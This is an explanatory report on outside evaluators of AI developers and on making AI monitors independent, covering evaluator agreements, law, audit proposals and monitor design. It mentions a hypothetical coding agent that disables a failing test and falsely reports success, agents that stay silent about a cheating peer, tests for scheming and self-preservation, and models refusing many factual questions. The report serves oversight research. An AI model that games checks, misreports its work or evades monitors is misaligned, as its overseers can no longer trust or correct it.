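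OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening could keep out someone with a stake in a rival, a conflict that AEF-1 doesn't cover. But it also gives OpenAI a say over who examines it, and OpenAI could use a conflict of interest as a pretext for rejecting a known critic.

Goodfire is harder to describe as an independent assessor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's internal use, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might receive another offer. Goodfire's work could be very useful for making models safer and still give the public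 little information about how safe they are.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but evaluators still depend on OpenAI for their next invitation.

### Redactions and what employees say

Evaluators have gained more control over what they publish. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, METR reviewed the company's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. OpenAI's guidelines kept the scope narrow, and METR made 17 recommendations within it. That October, METR (2025) disclosed in a post about the review that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit the post to OpenAI for review and approval. A year later, Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's agreement also bars OpenAI from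 asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

That last rule is useful but hard to apply. Evidence of a serious fault in an unreleased model will usually be confidential as well as unfavourable, so OpenAI could often give a valid reason for removing it. Transluce's agreement goes further and rules out publishing any results about internal-only models. If Transluce's staff found that such a model had deceived its users, the full finding would go to OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee but not to the public.

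The committee also hears disputes about access or redactions. Transluce takes these to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and can go to the committee directly if that fails. The committee's members may well be willing to overrule executives, but they are insiders, because the committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and owns a large stake in it.

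In September OpenAI had also published the principles it wants outside assessors to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of them is allowing time to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing a flaw too early can help attackers. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days and then publishes whether or not the flaw is fixed. A fixed deadline prevents a developer from using the delay to block publication. It would also help if the evaluator published the original finding along with the fix, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

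Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish information based on what an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and report that. If the records it is allowed to see don't cover August, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account, and OpenAI can decline.

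A sensible reason for such a rule is that employees can be mistaken or out of date, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence most likely to reveal a fault the evaluator had not thought to look for. Asking for an attestation may also show OpenAI which employee talked, which would matter to staff who remember the dismissals earlier in the autumn.

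### Does this amount to employee-level access?

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had just promised something similar. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil the pledge. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The critics mostly argue that evaluators are given a set task and lack an employee's freedom to investigate. An employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague, search old messages and look into another team's work. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the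 team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but he was also its technical contact for two outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, so he knows what evaluators ask for and receive.

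Apollo Research had already published a standard by which to judge the pilot. Seven weeks before the announcement, its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

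The pilot meets part of that standard. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on training, testing and internal use, far more than a check of the final model. However, Apollo works under "scoped rules of access", and the scope may have turned out narrower than it expected. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article also reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

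OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. This is only partly right. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, though no company has to follow them. OpenAI also said that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Anthropic gave a METR team access like an employee's, which suggests that broader access is possible, even if OpenAI has its own reasons to limit it, such as security.

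The evaluators' main safeguard is that they can tell the public about the limits. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined. This offers real protection because a company seeking to reassure the public gains little from a report that explains why its conclusions are weak.

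How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often the company refuses. Suppose one in five of the statements that Apollo wants to publish would damage OpenAI, and the rest are merely confidential. If OpenAI declines to attest to 80% of the damaging statements and 20% of the others, a declined statement has a 50% chance of being damaging, up from 20% before the refusal. If it declines everything as a matter of policy, the chance stays at 20% and readers learn nothing from the refusal. A company could make its refusals uninformative by refusing routinely, although a long list of refusals would itself be embarrassing.

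Meta-transparency affects what a report discloses, but much of the critics' complaint is about how much of the training gets examined. If a report admits that nobody examined the rest of the training, that keeps readers from trusting the report too much, but any faults in the unexamined part remain undiscovered.

### What the law requires

European law gives outside evaluators the firmest support. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The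 company still chooses the evaluator. The code requires companies to give evaluators appropriate access but describes that access only in general terms, so companies and evaluators can disagree about how much an evaluator should see.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's information is not enough or when the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, including the developer's competitors. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

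The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April 2026 the Commission had a draft of more detailed rules that would also cover model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access the company gives its employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed this in its comments on the draft because it would leave less room for long legal battles. If the Commission adopts that wording, its evaluators will have a legal claim to the employee-level access that OpenAI's assessors lack.

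American law mostly requires companies to describe their evaluations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but as enacted it does not require them to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the act. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

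California's law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate or act. It does not list embedded evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have less protection than an employee who reports it to the attorney general.

A New York City rule does define independence, but for a much simpler kind of AI. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. An auditor does not count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it is employed by or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor at any point during the audit. Like AEF-1, the rule does not exclude an auditor whose job with either company ended just before the audit or starts just after it. Employers also arrange their own audits and largely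 decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have had no tool that the law covered, but outsiders could not tell which.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the same city law as an example of one too narrow in scope to change much. It also describes a wave of newer US measures, including state laws and executive action. Federal legislation had been proposed but not passed when the article appeared in September.

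The table compares the arrangements that give an outside evaluator a defined role.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who controls publication | Ties that bar an evaluator | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 pilot | Agreement between METR and each company | METR's donors; companies supply free model use | METR, after companies decide which non-public details it may use | METR's own policy bars company funding | No outside body |
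| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreement, with OpenAI approving the staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only results | OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts | OpenAI's executives and board committee |
| White House accord | The developer | Left to the developer | Not defined | Not defined | A committee of the company's board |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer reports to the Commission | Evaluators must be independent | The Commission, through the AI Act |
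| Evaluation ordered under the AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Ties to any AI provider | The Commission, with fines |
| New York City hiring audits | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | The employer publishes a summary | Work on the tool; jobs or financial interests during the audit | The city, with fines |

Only an evaluation ordered under the AI Act takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. This arrangement also depends most on a single public body, the Commission, which may order such evaluations only rarely. A company could go for years without one, whereas METR and Transluce are working with developers now.

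### Proposals that go further

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from AAL-1, an audit of a company's systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They suggest AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2, which needs deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The OpenAI pilots rely on records that OpenAI selects, and those whose evaluators have given a length last between six weeks and four months, so the pilots are much closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-4.

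The levels describe how much an auditor relies on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could establish for itself, without the company's attestation, whether someone had switched off a monitor in August. The levels do not determine who chooses the auditor, so a company could pay for deep access and still pick a firm that tends to read ambiguous evidence in the company's favour.

Independent verification organisations would be licensed or accredited bodies that certify models against specific claims or requirements. Kalkar and colleagues propose banning these bodies from selling advice, which would remove the conflict created by side business, and rechecking their work, which would give them a reason to avoid careless reports. Accreditation alone achieves much less. Gujarat's pollution auditors were also certified, and they missed about two thirds of violations.

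Letting companies shop among verifiers makes a faulty system more likely to be certified, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five verifiers, each with an independent 80% chance of finding a certain fault. A verifier assigned at random would miss the fault 20% of the time. A company that could quietly try one after another until it received a certificate would succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Requiring companies to register each assessment before it begins would reveal the failed attempts, much as trial registers reveal unpublished drug trials.

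Pooled funding addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, bring together the founding members of an AI Assessment Fund and provide its first capital. This is practical because the companies already cooperate there and have the money, but it also means that the companies under evaluation would help write the fund's first rules, including how it chooses evaluators.

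| Proposal | Conflict it reduces | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Reliance on the company for evidence | The company may still choose and pay the auditor |
| Independent verification organisations | Side business and, with rechecks, careless or false reports | Companies can shop for a lenient verifier |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one company's fees | Companies still control access and could cut their contributions together |

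The proposals could be combined, with a pooled fund assigning accredited verifiers to carry out audits at a stated level. Even then, a company could refuse access to an assigned verifier it disliked unless a law or binding contract required it to give access. The Commission's powers under the AI Act are the closest existing model for such a law, but they cover only evaluators the Commission appoints, so they would not help a nonprofit that a company had stopped inviting.

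## How can an AI monitor be made more independent?

Rules about fees and access don't correct blind spots that a monitor shares with its agent. To address these, a developer can use another company's model as the monitor, add checks that don't involve AI, or have people re-examine a sample of the monitor's decisions. Developers can also test each other's models and measure how often an agent and its monitor miss the same faults. Researchers have most closely studied the use of another company's model, which usually helps, but less than one would expect from the number of models.

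### Using another developer's model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine kinds of problem, including Sudoku, school mathematics and questions of fact. One model answered each problem and a second judged whether the answer was right. The study measured the benefit of this check as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

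Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points over the model alone. If the checker accepts only 10 of the wrong answers, the gain rises to 24 points.

Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, less when it was another model from the same family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. They may gain little from checking their own answers because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

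Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba made both, so their results concern differences between models more than between companies. When the checking model came from a different family than the model it checked, the gain was smaller the more alike their answers were. A developer choosing a monitor should therefore compare each candidate's answers with those of the model it will monitor, rather than rely on which company made it. The gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

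A panel of several companies' models does not reliably beat the best single model. Kohli's panel of nine judges barely beat its best member on the main task, and on two other sets of questions the best judge won clearly (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Kohli explains that panels looked better in earlier research because they were compared with the average judge. Kohli's panel also beat the average judge, by 4.5 percentage points on the main task. The best judge on the main task was not the best on the second, so a panel still protects a developer that does not know which model to pick.

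Adding judges or weighting their votes helped little. Five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine. Weighting votes by accuracy, or by each judge's estimated error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Shared instructions may be partly why the judges' errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families under the same prompt did not make their errors independent.

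Mixed panels may do more to reduce favouritism. Awuni and colleagues compared panels of different make-up with one that balanced four model families, and the make-up changed the outcome of 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. A balanced panel prevents one family's bias from deciding the result, though its verdict is not necessarily right. It also does not correct a bias that all the families share. Even MiniMax-M2.7, a strong judge in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

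An outside monitor can also be too weak to help. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested how well models find errors in difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was a weaker checker than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and could not identify the errors in stronger models' answers. GPT-5 was more reliable at criticising its own answers than Gemini was. All three models are now old, but the same problem could arise whenever an agent is much more capable than its monitor.

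Suppose an agent commits 100 faults, 10 of which fall in its model family's blind spot. A strong monitor from the same family misses those 10 and a tenth of the other 90, so it catches 81. A weaker monitor from another company doesn't share the blind spot but misses 40% of all faults, so it catches 60. Replacing the first monitor with the second would therefore let 21 more faults through. Running both would catch about 92 if their misses outside the blind spot were unrelated, but it would also produce more false alarms.

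Models also differ in how readily they report what they find. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Anthropic's Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other models in 0% to 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made no clear difference (31% of those told reported the peer, compared with 29% of those not told). The choice of model could therefore matter much more for reporting than for detection. But these agents were working in a team with the cheating agent, and a monitor explicitly told to report cheating might do so whoever built it.

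A developer that has to use a copy of the agent as its monitor can still improve the check. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why a model can find errors in its own work. A copy that examines finished work can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim at a time and look up sources that the agent never consulted. It can also follow a checklist written by people, which may include requirements that every attempt overlooked. The list does not show how much each of these contributes.

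### Checks that involve no AI

Suppose a company orders 100 chairs, receives 80 and gets an invoice for 100. A simple program that compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice will flag the mismatch every time, even if the supplier sends a persuasive explanation. But if the chairs cost twice the market price and the order and invoice agree, the program won't detect the overcharge.

Software developers can use similar checks. If a coding agent disables a failing test and reports that every test passed, a program can run the original tests again on a clean machine and expose the false report. The program would not detect that the agent had copied customers' data to an outside server. Someone would have to anticipate that risk and write a separate rule for network traffic.

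Such programs share no training data with the agent, but they can still share some of its weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a rule that reads its records through the agent's software inherits that software's faults. The person who configures the agent may also write the rule. If that person thinks refunds under $500 need no approval, but the actual limit is $50, the agent will pay a $300 refund and the rule will allow it.

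A rule can also work as written but measure the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that tracked changes to public web pages. A rule that compared only page lengths would have missed 294 of the 298 pages that changed, because their length stayed the same. In 74 cases, the tracking program had stopped at its size limit of about 8 megabytes, so its record may have covered only part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every record state whether the reading was complete, which cases it covers and what it leaves out.

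Engineers expect a shared cause to account for about 0.5% to 5% of failures in electronic safety systems of diverse design. For AI models from different companies, Ghanem and Al-Bander put the figure at up to 46%, so they recommend adding rules to a panel of such models. They assume this would lower the figure to 5%. No published study appears to have measured how many faults such rules catch that an AI monitor misses.

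### People who recheck a sample

People's mistakes overlap less than AI models' mistakes do. Kohli's AI panel scored 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) quotes a researcher's view, from an analysis of the Hugging Face incident, that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

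They can read a random sample, which has to include cases the monitor passed. Rechecking only flagged cases would show how many alarms were false but not how many faults the monitor missed.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a month. The monitor flags 2,000 of them, including 900 real faults, and passes the other 998,000. Reviewers read n of the passed cases, chosen at random, and find no faults. If the true fault rate among passed cases were r, the chance of finding none would be (1−r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this bound, assuming each case takes five minutes to review.

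| Passed cases read, with no faults found | Reviewers' time | Missed faults could number up to | Miss rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | about 10,000 | 92% |
| 3,000 | 250 hours | about 1,000 | 53% |
| 30,000 | 2,500 hours | about 100 | 10% |

Even if a monitor misses nine faults in ten, a sample of 300 cases it passed can have no faults in it. Estimating how many faults the monitor misses takes even more work than setting an upper limit on that number. If it misses 100 faults a month, reviewers would have to read about 133,000 passed cases to estimate the number to within 50% either way.

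Reviewers can save time by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed faults are among the 20,000 cases that scored just below the alarm threshold. Reading 2,000 of those cases would take about 167 hours and turn up eight faults on average, which scales up to an estimate of 80. The reviewers would still need a random sample of everything else, because a fault the monitor cannot recognise will usually get a low score. To find shared blind spots, reviewers would do better to look at cases where another company's model disagrees with the monitor.

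Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the monitor's, to limit automation bias. They should not report to the team that wants to release the agent. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much such rechecks improve the detection of faults in AI agents.

### Developers testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The companies wanted to find blind spots in their internal testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

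OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 stuck to their instructions well when a user tried to override them. They did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. When OpenAI tested whether the models made up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall.

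Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, among other things. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI accepted that its models could improve on flattery and cooperation with misuse.

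The exchange widened the range of tests. Anthropic tested for whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which OpenAI had not made a priority. Such tests could find faults that a developer's own staff never thought to look for. But OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and its summary doesn't count the faults that only the outsiders detected, so the size of the gain is unknown.

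The comparison between the companies' models was also imperfect. OpenAI's staff had developed some of the attacks against OpenAI's own models, so those attacks may have missed weaknesses in the Claude models. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. These may have been ordinary errors, but they show why someone should check a rival's findings.

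A competitor has no obvious reason to protect the company it tests, but it may gain if that company's models look unsafe. This conflict should be easier to manage than an evaluator's leniency, because a developer can rerun a test to dispute a false accusation but has nothing to dispute when the tester leaves out a true finding. Rivals might also be lenient with each other in the hope of getting the same treatment. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would keep out competitors without making AI much safer.

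According to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude soon after the exercise, citing terms that forbid customers from using it to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the withdrawal had nothing to do with the safety tests.

The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* that they came close to a deal to test each other's models. Ehsan adds that the deal reached the contract stage before falling through for unknown reasons. In Ehsan's view, a developer has several reasons to hesitate. Its rival would learn where its models are weak and could train a cheaper model on those models' answers. A written warning from the rival would also increase the developer's legal liability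 if it released the model anyway.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Common standards could make test results easier to compare, but companies that write their own standards have a reason to keep them lenient.

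Some cross-testing needs no contract. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. A competitor or a university can run it on any model it can access, but would still need the developer's permission to test unreleased models and internal monitors.

### Measuring the overlap of misses

A developer can test whether its monitor is independent enough by assembling a set of known faults and checking which ones the agent and the monitor each recognise. The table shows a constructed example with 400 faults, 80 of which the agent fails to recognise.

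| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed, out of 400 | 60 (15%) | 80 (20%) |
| Faults missed by both the agent and the monitor | 36 | 20 |
| Overlap expected if their misses were unrelated | 12 | 16 |
| Share of the agent's 80 misses that the monitor catches | 55% | 75% |

Monitor B is the better choice for this agent, although a developer that compared only overall miss rates would choose Monitor A. The set also has to be large enough. With 80 agent misses, if the measured rates are 55% and 75%, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 percentage points.

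Direct measurement also helps when nobody outside the company knows how a monitor was built. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule that "unknown is not independent", an auditor whose origins are secret gets one of their two lowest grades for technical independence. A high overlap on known faults could reveal an undisclosed relationship between two models. If the overlap were low, that would be reassuring even for two models from the same company, at least for the kinds of fault in the set.

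Outsiders need the result for each fault, because an average doesn't show whether two models miss the same ones. Goel and colleagues note that two models can each be right half the time but fail on completely different questions, and they urge researchers to publish results question by question. A developer could publish the results under code numbers and keep the faults secret, so that nobody can train a model on them or learn how to evade the monitor. An outside evaluator would then have to confirm that the faults were realistic and that the developer had not left out any with embarrassing results.

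No leading developer appears to publish this overlap for its own agents and monitors. A developer that did would have to measure it again whenever it changed the agent or the monitor.

### Secrecy, cost, delay and scarce suppliers

An outside monitor has to read the agent's records, which may contain customers' files, unreleased code and details of the company's security. If a competitor runs the monitor, the records would also show the competitor how the agent works. A developer can avoid sending out its records by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but that model may be much weaker than the agent.

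If the monitor is a rival's model, the rival's terms may also ban using it to improve competing products. The rival might then argue that a developer broke the ban by training its agent to avoid faults the monitor had flagged.

A second AI monitor of similar price would roughly double the cost of monitoring if it read every action. A developer could limit it to riskier actions, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company. Waiting for the second monitor would also slow the agent. A three-second wait for each of 200 actions would add ten minutes to a task. The monitor could read the actions afterwards instead, but it would then find some harmful actions too late to prevent them.

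Few companies make models capable enough to check a leading agent, and most of them compete with the agent's developer. The monitor's supplier could raise its price or withdraw access, so the developer would need a replacement that it had already tested on the same known faults. If most developers chose the same outside monitor, one blind spot could cause all of them to miss the same fault.
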